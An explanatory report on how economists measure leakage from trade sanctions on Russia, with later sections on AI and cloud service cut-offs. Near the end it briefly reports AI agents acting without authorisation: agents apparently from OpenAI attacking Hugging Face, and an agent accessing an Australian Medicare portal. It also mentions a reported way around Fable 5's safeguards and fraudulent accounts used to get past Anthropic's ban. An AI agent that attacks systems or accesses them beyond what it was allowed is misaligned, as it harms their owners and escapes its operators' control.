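Most of the EU's bans were in place by mid-March 2022. By July 2024, bans by Russia's main trading partners covered more than 36% of its pre-war imports, according to calculations in *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion, so Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) compiles them from the records of 38 partner countries. Some researchers also have Russian customs records of individual shipments up to December 2023.

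### Two records of the same shipment

When a German company sells engine parts to Armenia, German customs records an export and Armenian customs records an import. Economists compare the two records, a method they call *mirror statistics*. The importer's figure is usually a little higher, because it includes freight and insurance and because customs officers watch imports more closely to tax them. A sudden change in the ratio between the two figures suggests something happened to the goods on the way.

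*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares what the EU and Britain recorded exporting to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with what those countries recorded importing. All three belong to a customs union with Russia. From 2017 to 2021, recorded imports of a typical product roughly matched recorded exports. In 2022, recorded imports as a share of recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and in 2023 the share fell further. More than $2 billion of goods a year left Europe without appearing in the import records. For one group of engine parts, recorded imports fell from 95% of recorded exports in 2021 to 17% in 2022.

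Lorries from Europe to these countries often cross Russia, so the cargo probably stayed in Russia. This saved traders the cost of hauling goods to Central Asia and back. The study found no such gap for India, which trades with both sides but has no land border with the customs union. For other neutral neighbours of the union, the gap was about a tenth as large, probably because a border post there records whether goods leave the union.

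A gap in mirror statistics shows that goods went missing, but not where they went. Some importers may have declared less to save tax, although that would not explain why the gap opened in 2022 or why it was wider for banned goods. The method also misses goods that are recorded on arrival in Kyrgyzstan and then travel on to Russia, as well as smuggling that neither country records. It cannot be used where one side publishes no usable figures. Chupilkin and colleagues had to leave out Austria, France and Malta as exporters, and Tajikistan and Turkmenistan publish no detailed import data.

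### Neighbours that buy more and sell more

To trace goods that reach Russia through a neighbouring country, analysts look for countries whose imports of a banned product rise together with their exports of it to Russia. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* describes a surge in exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus that was far too large for local demand to explain, with Germany and Italy prominent among the sellers. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. The European exporter may not know where the goods end up.

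Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that extra exports of banned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan came to around $5 billion over March to December of 2022 and 2023. About half of that total was goods lost in transit. The extra exports replaced less than 10% of the fall in direct European exports of such goods to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), the later version of the study, repeats the estimate of less than 10%.

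Individual products differed widely from the average. For more than 450 product groups, the extra exports to the three countries replaced over half of the lost direct trade. Direct sales of cars with large engines fell by $606 million, while exports to the three countries rose by $274 million from almost nothing, a replacement rate of 45%. For portable computers, the rate was well above 100%.

This method works best for small countries. Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy so much from the West that goods meant for Russia hardly show in their totals. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, therefore do not count any rise in exports to these places as evasion. Trade inside the customs union is also poorly recorded, and an analyst who adds a neighbour's purchases to its onward sales counts the same goods twice.

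Risinger and Hilgenstock of the KSE Institute track 50 types of "common high priority" goods that Russia's weapons industry needs, such as chips, navigation equipment, bearings and machine tools. They report that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half and stayed down. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland stopped selling almost at once, but South Korea and Taiwan still reported sizeable exports until early 2023. China's share of the total rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

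They find little evidence that Western suppliers moved these goods through the customs union on a large scale, except for network equipment, which went mostly to Kazakhstan. bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* relays a different account, in which shipments of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025. Both may be right, because a small flow can grow quickly and still be a small share of the total.

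Hong Kong is a more likely route for chips. It took over most of the Western countries' former sales of processors and other integrated circuits, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that Western-made chips still account for much of this trade. The first seller's paperwork need not name the final user, as with the chips that reached Huawei through a Chinese design company.

The fall by more than half is uncertain because it comes from figures that Russia's trading partners report, and a country that fears secondary sanctions has reason to hide some of its exports. But the quantity probably fell even more than the value, according to the first edition of KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026).

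### Banned goods against permitted ones

Kyrgyzstan's imports could have grown for reasons unrelated to sanctions, such as a stronger currency. Comparing banned with permitted goods helps to rule these out, as comparing excluded with unlisted banks did for euro payments. Analysts then check whether exports of the banned goods to other countries also grew, since a worldwide boom in laptops would raise sales to Kyrgyzstan too.

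Economists call this a *triple difference*: before against after, banned against permitted, and Russia's neighbours against the rest of the world. Chupilkin and colleagues' equation is, in simplified form:

log(exports) = β × (after the ban × banned product × neighbour) + product-country effect + product-month effect + country-month effect + error

As in the equation for bank payments, the separate effects account for other influences, and β measures the extra growth in exports of banned goods. Exports of banned goods from the EU and Britain to the three neighbours rose by roughly 20–45% more than exports of permitted goods.

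Egorov and colleagues applied the idea to Russia's own customs records. They compiled the ban lists of nine major trading partners by hand, counting the EU as one, and found about 72,000 pairings of a country with a product it had banned. The lists differed, so a product banned by one partner was often permitted by another. Imports under a ban fell by 60% on average compared with permitted imports, and by nearly 80% by the end of 2023.

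Imports of the same products from ten countries friendly to Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose by about 150%. The records show where each item was made and where it was shipped from, so Egorov and colleagues could separate rerouting from substitution. Almost all of the increase was rerouting, mostly of goods from the sanctioning countries. The true share may be higher, because importers had an incentive to lie about origin.

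Russia's imports of banned products from all sources combined fell by 31%, about half the fall in direct trade. This estimate is uncertain, because a second test, which uses the month when each product was first banned, gives a fall of only 18%. Both tests give rarely traded products about the same weight as common ones, so they describe a typical product better than they describe Russia's total import bill. The value of monthly imports of products banned by at least one country fell from a pre-war peak of $24 billion to $14 billion in March 2022, then recovered to about $18 billion in 2023.

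The study also measured how the lost imports affected Russian companies. Those that had imported from sources later banned lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. These companies would have lost less if smuggled goods had replaced the imports missing from customs records.

The comparison assumes that the bans did not affect permitted goods, which is only partly true. Many companies also stopped permitted sales to Russia, which makes the bans look weaker than they were. Some product codes also cover both banned and permitted goods. For example, one code includes champagne, which the EU banned, and prosecco, which it did not.

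An exporter can also declare a banned product as a similar permitted one. For example, the EU allows sales of dental X-ray machines to Russia but bans sales of X-ray machines for non-medical use. Chupilkin and colleagues checked 1,379 product groups that sit next to banned ones in the customs classification. Exports of these products to Russia's neighbours became slightly more likely, but they found no sign that false declarations mattered much overall.

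### Parallel imports

A *parallel import* is a genuine branded product that a trader brings into a country without the trademark owner's consent. Before the war, trademark owners could ask Russian courts to stop such imports, which let them choose who sold their products in Russia. In spring 2022 the Russian government removed this protection for a list of goods and brands. A Russian shop could then legally sell phones that a trader had bought in Dubai.

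The change affected only Russian law, so a European who knowingly sells a banned machine for delivery to Russia still breaks EU law. But if a company left Russia voluntarily and no ban covers its product, a parallel import may break no law anywhere, though it still counts as leakage from the company's withdrawal.

These imports are hard to see in Western export records because a phone that an American company designs and a Chinese factory assembles may never pass through a sanctioning country. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) traces them with Russian customs records that name the trademark and the seller. Before 2022, for instance, a trading company in Ireland handled nearly all Russian purchases of one major American electronics brand. After March 2022, traders in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Serbia and elsewhere took over, and imports returned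 to about their earlier level. The number of product types fell from about 60 to ten, then recovered to above 40 by the end of the year.

That brand recovered unusually well. Direct sales of Western brands fell by around 70% overall. By 2023, sales through traders in neutral countries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial goods and in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Brands from neutral countries had replaced a further 39% of the lost industrial trade and 23% of the lost dual-use trade. About 40% of the lost industrial trade and nearly 60% of the lost dual-use trade had not been replaced.

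Before the war, a single importer typically dominated Russian purchases of each Western-branded product. Many new importers then entered. Official distributors' loss of legal protection would explain this, but so would their departure. Routes that nobody had used before for a given brand and product carried 23% of Western-branded imports by value, and 69% of importing firms used them.

Company exits reduced trade and shifted more of the remaining trade into these channels. Where a trademark owner had announced a full withdrawal, the share of its goods that came through neutral traders rose 44 percentage points more than it did for neutral brands. Where the owner had only paused new investment, it rose 21 points more.

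| Study | Goods counted as replacements | Share of lost trade replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues, transit study | Western exports through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | Under 10% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, trademark study | Western brands sold by neutral traders outside the customs union | About 20% (industrial and dual-use goods) |
| Egorov and colleagues | The same products from any country, whoever made them | About half |

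The first two shares hardly overlap because the Russian customs records barely cover trade inside the customs union. The third share is higher partly because it includes substitution.

### What Russia pays

Goods that pass through more hands usually cost more, so a price rise for banned goods is a further sign of rerouting. Customs records seldom give true prices, so analysts divide a shipment's value by its weight or the number of items and call the result the *unit value*.

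Chupilkin and colleagues found that unit values of Western-branded goods in Russia rose about 25% more than those of the same products under neutral brands. The premium began to grow in May 2022 and levelled off in mid-2023. It applied to about 35% of Russia's imports, which would add roughly 9% to the total import bill. CEPII (2025), a French research centre, estimates a similar rise of 12% in Russian import prices and attributes it mainly to higher margins for suppliers in countries that had imposed no sanctions.

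Other estimates range from nothing to 300%.

| Goods | Compared with | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|
| Western brands (Chupilkin and colleagues) | Same products under neutral brands | About 25% |
| All imports (CEPII) | Before the invasion | 12% |
| Exports to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Chupilkin and colleagues) | Before the sanctions | About 70% |
| Battlefield goods from China (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | What China's other customers pay | About 300% in 2025 |
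| Battlefield goods from all suppliers (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | World price | Under 50% for most of the war |
| All banned products (Egorov and colleagues) | Permitted products | No clear rise |

A mark-up of 300% means Russia pays four times as much as China's other customers. The two figures for battlefield goods are compatible because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. If China usually sells a part well below the world price, four times China's usual price may be only moderately above the world price. Russia also buys communications equipment at a discount from suppliers outside China. It already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities, so sanctions do not explain the full 300%.

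The weakness of all these estimates is that one product code can cover both good and bad versions of a product. If a Russian factory replaces a $100,000 German machine with a $60,000 one of lower quality, the unit value falls even if the factory overpaid for the new one. This might be why Egorov and colleagues found no rise.

Invoices can also be false. The EU bans many luxury goods only above a price limit, typically €300, and the unit values of luxury goods sold directly to Russia fell about 30% relative to the level otherwise expected. Exporters may have switched to cheaper goods or invoiced the same goods at lower prices.

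### Parts in captured weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart Russian missiles, drones and other equipment and publish lists of the foreign parts inside. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that the investigators regularly find Western components covered by export controls. These components must have reached Russia, whatever anyone declared to customs, and their markings may help the manufacturers trace the first buyers.

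Examining recovered weapons does not show how many parts arrived or when. A chip in a missile fired in 2024 may have been stockpiled in Russia since 2021, unless its production date is after the ban. Investigators also see only the weapons they can recover, which may not be typical.

Egorov and colleagues used these lists to find the matching customs codes. Their statistical test suggests that the bans did not reduce imports of components used directly in weapons, even though imports of most other banned products fell. But in their unadjusted figures, imports of a broader group, which includes machinery for making weapons, stayed below the 2021 level. The halving that Risinger and Hilgenstock found is consistent with this second result. The two teams used different lists and records, and no study has yet reconciled their findings.

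Weapons parts could plausibly have got through while other imports fell, because a missile needs few chips and a government at war will pay almost any price for them.

### A worked estimate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the sanctioning countries used to sell Russia machines worth 100 a year. After a ban, direct sales fall to 10 at unchanged prices. Russia's neighbours now sell it 45 more than their earlier trend would predict, at prices 40% above the old direct price.

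Adding 10 and 45 suggests that 55% of the trade survived, but this measures money. At the higher price, 45 buys only as many machines as 45/1.4, or about 32, used to buy. The remaining quantity is therefore:

10 + 45/1.4 = 42.1

About 42% of the old quantity still arrives. The remaining flow on the direct link is 10%, and leakage through neighbours is 32%. Russia spends 55 on machines that used to cost 42.

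The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of the price difference reflects better machines, the divisor is 1.2 and the result is 47.5%. If the neighbours' sales would have grown by 15 anyway, only 30 of the growth is excess and the result drops to 31%. The analyst must also subtract any machines the neighbours made themselves, which are substitution, and add any that vanished in transit, since these never appear in the neighbours' sales.

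### Oil and machinery

From December 2022, the EU and the other G7 countries stopped buying most Russian seaborne crude. Russia's crude sales to the sanctioning countries fell by about 90%, but the total volume it exported hardly changed because tankers took the oil to India, China and Turkey instead.

By July 2026 Russia was exporting close to a record 4.2 million barrels of crude a day, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026), partly because attacks on refineries had left more oil to sell unrefined. Exports of refined products fell to a record low of 1.0 million barrels a day.

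The G7 countries wanted Russian oil to stay on the world market, so most of these redirected sales are not leakage. They let other buyers have the oil but capped the price for those who used Western ships or insurance. Sales within the cap are exempted flows, and revenue is a better test of the policy than volume. In January 2026 Russia shipped 4.5% more oil by sea than a year earlier but earned $4.6 billion less, according to Dodonov and colleagues, a fall of about 29%. Lower world prices probably explain part of the fall in earnings.

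Some of the oil trade is hard to observe because tankers switch off the transponders that broadcast their position. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2025) compared transponder records with satellite radar, which detects movement in a port whether or not ships are broadcasting. The two agreed at Russian ports until the invasion. Afterwards, radar activity at Baltic and Black Sea ports roughly doubled relative to the transponder record, while the gap between the two stayed flat in the Far East. An analyst who relied on transponders alone would therefore exaggerate the shift of trade to Russia's Pacific ports. But radar measures arriving cargo better than departing cargo, so it is a weak guide to how much oil leaves.

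Specialised machinery is much harder to redirect than oil. Many refineries can process Russian crude, and a tanker can change course at sea. A machine tool often comes from one of a few manufacturers, which installs it, updates its software and supplies spare parts, so the maker knows where it is. In the trademark study, direct imports of Western industrial goods in 2023 were about a ninth of their 2021 level. American exports of about 30 types of oil and gas equipment almost ceased, and Chupilkin and colleagues found no clear sign of another route, though the sample was small.

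Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group on the battlefield list whose imports have increased since the controls began. Russia used to buy nearly all of them from Western countries and their allies. It now depends on Chinese models, for which it pays about four times as much as China's other customers do. China had manufacturers that could replace the Western ones, and Russian arms factories were willing to pay the higher price. For other machinery, one or both of these conditions may be missing.

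*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) models this with δ, the share of trade that still passes over the severed link, and τ, the share of the displaced trade that does not move to another partner. The loss is τ × (1 − δ). In the invented example, δ is 0.10 and τ is 58/90, or about 0.64, so the loss is 58%. For crude oil, τ is close to zero. For Western industrial goods, the trademark study implies a τ of about 0.4 by value.

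In the model, buyers turn to their existing suppliers and never form new links. That may be reasonable for the first weeks after a ban, but over a longer period the model underestimates leakage, since new routes eventually carried almost a quarter of Russia's Western-branded imports.

### How fast the routes opened, and what slowed them

European exports of banned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were clearly above normal in April 2022, about a month after most of the bans, and kept rising through the summer. Neutral traders' share of Western brands also started to rise in April. In Egorov and colleagues' data, the increase in goods from friendly countries becomes statistically clear in the fourth month after a ban. Neutral traders overtook direct sellers of Western industrial goods in the second half of 2022, and their share levelled off only in mid-2023. A planner should therefore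 expect the first rerouted goods after one to four months and the full flow after about fifteen.

The best-documented enforcement step is the EU's ban on transit. At first, European companies could send banned goods across Russia to third countries. The EU prohibited this for dual-use goods in February 2023 and for goods that strengthen industry in June. The excess exports of banned goods to the three neighbours began to shrink in March 2023 and were still shrinking when the data ended in December, but exports of these goods remained well above normal.

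The decline was somewhat larger for dual-use goods, which suggests that the ban had an effect. But trade also fell in goods that the first ban did not cover. Chupilkin and colleagues think that traders had realised that Western governments knew about the trick and might punish intermediaries. The neighbours had reasons to let the trade continue. Handling the goods brought in money, and in 2022 the extra Western goods passing through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan were worth 8–11% of each country's annual output.

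In the spring of 2023, the flow through the three neighbours was shrinking, but the share of Western brands that reached Russia through traders elsewhere was still growing. Two years later, shipments of some battlefield goods through Central Asia were growing again, if the report that bne IntelliNews describes is right.

Banks' checks also reduced rerouting. Many exporters ask for a *letter of credit*, a bank's promise to pay once the shipping documents are in order, and the banks involved must check who the customer is. Exports to Russia's neighbours rose much less for products usually sold this way. This is consistent with Jiao and Wei's finding that trade bans alone did not reduce Russia's trade with non-Western countries, but financial sanctions did to some extent.

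The American threat against foreign banks in December 2023 had no immediate effect on the premium that Russia paid China for battlefield goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock show that this premium had already doubled in 2023, as Chinese sales grew, and kept rising until 2025. A price index does not capture the delayed and refused payments that followed the threat.

For oil, governments have mainly sanctioned individual tankers. Dodonov and colleagues report that only 140 of the 621 oil tankers sanctioned by at least one Western government loaded Russian oil in December 2025. Some of the others may have been at sea or waiting for cargo. Russia's seaborne oil exports were still higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, so it had found enough ships.

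## How fast AI and cloud services have been cut off

A company can switch off software or an AI model it provides over the internet faster than a bank can close its payment links or a chip foundry can stop deliveries. In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer on the day the US government ordered it to restrict them. Keeping such services off has been harder. In the seven cases below, two cut-offs lasted less than three weeks and one never happened.

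A *hosted service* runs on the supplier's computers, and customers reach it with an account or an access key. The supplier ends the service by disabling the account. No goods are in transit, and the customer cannot stockpile the service beforehand, although it can keep whatever the service has already produced. Google's quick withdrawal from Huawei depended on similar control. Most leading AI models are hosted. The exceptions are models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, whatever the developer later decides.

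| Target | Who acted | Announced | Access ended | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | Microsoft, after US sanctions | 6 April 2022 | By 22 April 2022 | Bank went bankrupt |
| Users in China | OpenAI | Late June 2024 | From 9 July 2024 | Access through Microsoft's cloud continued |
| Nayara Energy | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | 18 July 2025 | By 28 July 2025 | Service back on 30 July 2025 |
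| Chinese-owned companies | Anthropic | September 2025 | At once | Some access through false accounts |
| Anthropic, as a supplier to US agencies | US government | 27 February 2026 | Six months allowed | Agencies still using its models in June 2026 |
| Users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, on a US order | 12 June 2026 | Same day | Fable 5 back from 1 July 2026 |
| Cursor | OpenAI | 28 August 2026 | Planned for 12 November 2026 | New agreement on 2 December 2026 |

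### Two companies that lost Microsoft's services

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch lender whose main shareholder was Russia's Alfa Bank. The US put it on its sanctions list on 6 April 2022, according to Wessels, a Dutch scholar of insolvency law. Global Trade Review's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Microsoft then cut off the staff's email and that Amazon, the bank's cloud provider, gave notice of a similar step. A court in Amsterdam declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April, although it was solvent. Microsoft therefore cut off the email within sixteen days of the listing.

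The bank had lost its email, and sanctions had also paralysed its payment systems, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. An EU asset freeze on its Russian owners prevented Europeans from financing it. Because it could not make payments, the bank would probably have failed even with its email working. Sterling (2022) reports in *Amsterdam Trade Bank, part of Russia's Alfa Bank, declared bankrupt* that it had around 23,000 customers, with deposits insured up to €100,000 each.

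The cut-off also shut out the trustees the court had appointed to wind up the bank. They needed its emails, spreadsheets and committee minutes, which were on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft refused to give them full access because it feared American penalties, according to Techzine's *Microsoft hinders Amsterdam Trade Bank’s bankruptcy case*. On 3 May the court ordered Microsoft to open the records or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022) reports that a deal was close two days later. *General License No. 32* (2022), issued by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, allowed dealings needed to wind down the bank to continue until 12 July. Microsoft's caution was reasonable before OFAC issued that licence, but much less so afterwards.

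Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended the company's services, including email and Teams. Rediff (2025) dates the suspension to Monday 28 July, but it may have begun earlier, because the Delhi High Court issued notice on Nayara's petition against Microsoft that day. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing. The suspension therefore began within ten days of the sanctions and lasted between two and twelve days.

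In the meantime Nayara turned to Rediff, an email and news provider, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The refinery had to cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

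No court decided whether Microsoft had been required to cut off Nayara's service. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the EU sanctions, and that Nayara withdrew its petition once the service was back. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was still in discussions with the EU.

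Microsoft probably treated the two companies differently because different governments had imposed the sanctions. Amsterdam Trade Bank was on a sanctions list kept by the US, Microsoft's home country. Nayara was on an EU list, but it dealt with a Microsoft subsidiary in India, where EU law doesn't apply and a local court was ready to hear the complaint. Reopening an account takes as little effort as closing it, so a supplier under pressure can restore service at once.

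### OpenAI and Anthropic in China

OpenAI did not officially offer its models in China, but developers there reached them through resellers or private networks that hid their location. In late June 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told these users it would block their traffic from 9 July, giving them about two weeks' notice. Before the block began, Chinese suppliers, including Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu, offered cheap or free transfers to their own models. Chinese businesses could also still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft said its offer had not changed. Nobody has published figures on how much of the earlier traffic moved to Azure.

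Anthropic already refused customers in China. In September 2025 it also barred, with immediate effect, companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operated. The EU applies the same ownership test to the subsidiaries of Russian banks. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ban would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so some of the barred companies must have been large customers.

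Some access continued under false names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they aimed to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called *distillation*. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese start-ups, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

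If Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter limits on China, is right, these accounts got through its ban, and its figures cover only the ones it caught. It has not said how much traffic came from China or from Chinese-owned firms before the ban, so nobody can calculate what share still gets through.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the closest a customer can come to stockpiling a hosted model. A company that has done this keeps some of the hosted model's capabilities after the supplier closes its account. A distilled model doesn't get used up as Huawei's stored chips did, but it falls behind as better models appear.

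### The US government's break with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over the use of its models in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on the models got six months to phase them out. In March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. This was apparently the first time the government had publicly given an American firm that label, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

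Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A federal judge in California paused it with a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court in Washington, which had the narrower case, denied a stay on 8 April.

In mid-June, about three and a half months after Trump's order, US officials and company executives said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, 2026). At the same time, Hegseth was writing that his department had permanently expelled the company.

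Most of that continued use was probably still allowed, because the six months had not yet passed. It is better evidence of how much the agencies depended on Anthropic. The government could stop using a product without anyone's permission, yet it gave itself six months to replace one supplier's models. The court case may also have made agencies less willing to hurry.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

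Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive computer security. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

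The Commerce Department, which had also listed Huawei, issued the order, again using export-control law. The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented because it applied controls on technology transfers to the use of a model. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

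Anthropic went further than required and switched both models off for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The suspension extended to partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

A supplier that cannot sort its traffic has to either block some that is permitted or let through some that should be blocked. The EU faced a similar problem in 2022. SWIFT could not separate energy payments from other payments, so the EU left whole banks connected.

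On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 from 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

During the suspension, users could still turn to Anthropic's older models and to OpenAI's models, which the order did not cover. When Anthropic tested the findings in the Amazon report, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. If the government wanted to prevent foreigners from doing what the report described, remaining function was therefore close to 100% throughout. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research centre at Georgetown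 University, also thought the government should expect similar abilities in OpenAI's and Google's models.

Mythos 5 was harder for security teams to replace. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Toner objected that the order took the technology away from allied governments just when they were supposed to use it for defence.

There is little evidence on how ordinary users switched. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) presents the suspension as an opening for Chinese models. In July, the programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable 5, but he was writing about Anthropic's subscription plans after the model's return (Willison, 2026). These are impressions, and a reliable estimate would need usage data from several suppliers. Fable 5 had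 also been available for only three days before the suspension, so few customers could have built anything that depended on it. Businesses would find it harder to lose a model they had used for a year.

### The cut-off of Cursor that did not happen

OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought Cursor, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, proposed ending access on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, and OpenAI said it would not give Cursor any new models during that time.

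On 2 December OpenAI extended access beyond the deadline under a new agreement with SpaceX, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the newest ones, under stronger rules on how SpaceX could use the models and their output. The long notice period protected developers, but it also gave the two companies time to bargain. A count of announcements would therefore include a cut-off that never took place, as it would for some of the promised exits from Russia.

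Even if the cut-off had been completed, Cursor's users could still have used OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to some of Cursor's features or installed OpenAI's coding extension in Cursor. OpenAI recommended the extension. Both routes would have counted as exempted flows, because OpenAI wanted to end its contract with Cursor but keep the developers as customers.

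### Depending on one supplier

Cursor was in a strong position because it already offered models from several suppliers. Engadget reports that its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, and that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude models in Cursor. The 5% figure comes from one side of a negotiation and doesn't measure how much those customers would have minded switching.

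A customer can usually replace a model more easily than a cloud service. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions can send the same questions to another model, test the answers, and rewrite the instructions where the answers differ. A cloud provider holds the customer's data and runs its programs, so the customer has to copy everything out before the account closes. The trustees of Amsterdam Trade Bank had to go to court to get copies of the bank's data.

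European governments have started to worry about this dependence. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. According to Lawfare, Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court, so the case is too uncertain to count as a cut-off.

In November 2025 the German software company SAP and Microsoft signed an agreement under which SAP would keep running Microsoft's cloud for government clients of SAP's Delos service even if a foreign government tried to cut it off, according to Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). Nobody has tested this arrangement in an emergency. If it works and others copy it, governments will find it harder to shut off a cloud customer by ordering the original supplier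 to do it.

### How long it took to trace the actions of AI agents

In all seven cases, whoever ordered the cut-off already knew the target. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. When one does something unauthorised, someone first has to notice and work out whose agent it is. Two incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long that can take.

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so it had noticed the attack within five days of its start. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

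The other incident took much longer to reach the authorities. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Some of that time may have passed after someone discovered the incident, but the two dates do not show how much.

Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to shut down Fable 5. If OpenAI had needed another 90 minutes to shut down its agents after tracing the attack on Hugging Face, the nine days spent finding the source would still have made up more than 99% of the response time, so even an instant shutdown would hardly have shortened the response.

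Two incidents are too few to give a typical figure, and they probably make detection look faster than it is, because incidents that nobody has noticed can't be included. A company under attack can still take some defensive steps before it knows who is responsible, such as closing its own systems to the attacker.

### Operators and outsiders

Most of the evidence on fast shutdowns comes from *operators*, the companies that run AI systems, stopping their own systems. Cutting off an operator from outside is a different task.

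OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the Hugging Face attack to them, and it later slowed development of its next model, Astra, because of security concerns, as Engadget reports. This tests whether an operator will act voluntarily once it knows about a problem, while the suspension of Fable 5 tests whether it will stop its own system on a government's orders. After the government sent a letter, Anthropic removed access using what S&P Global calls a global "kill switch", which only the company could operate.

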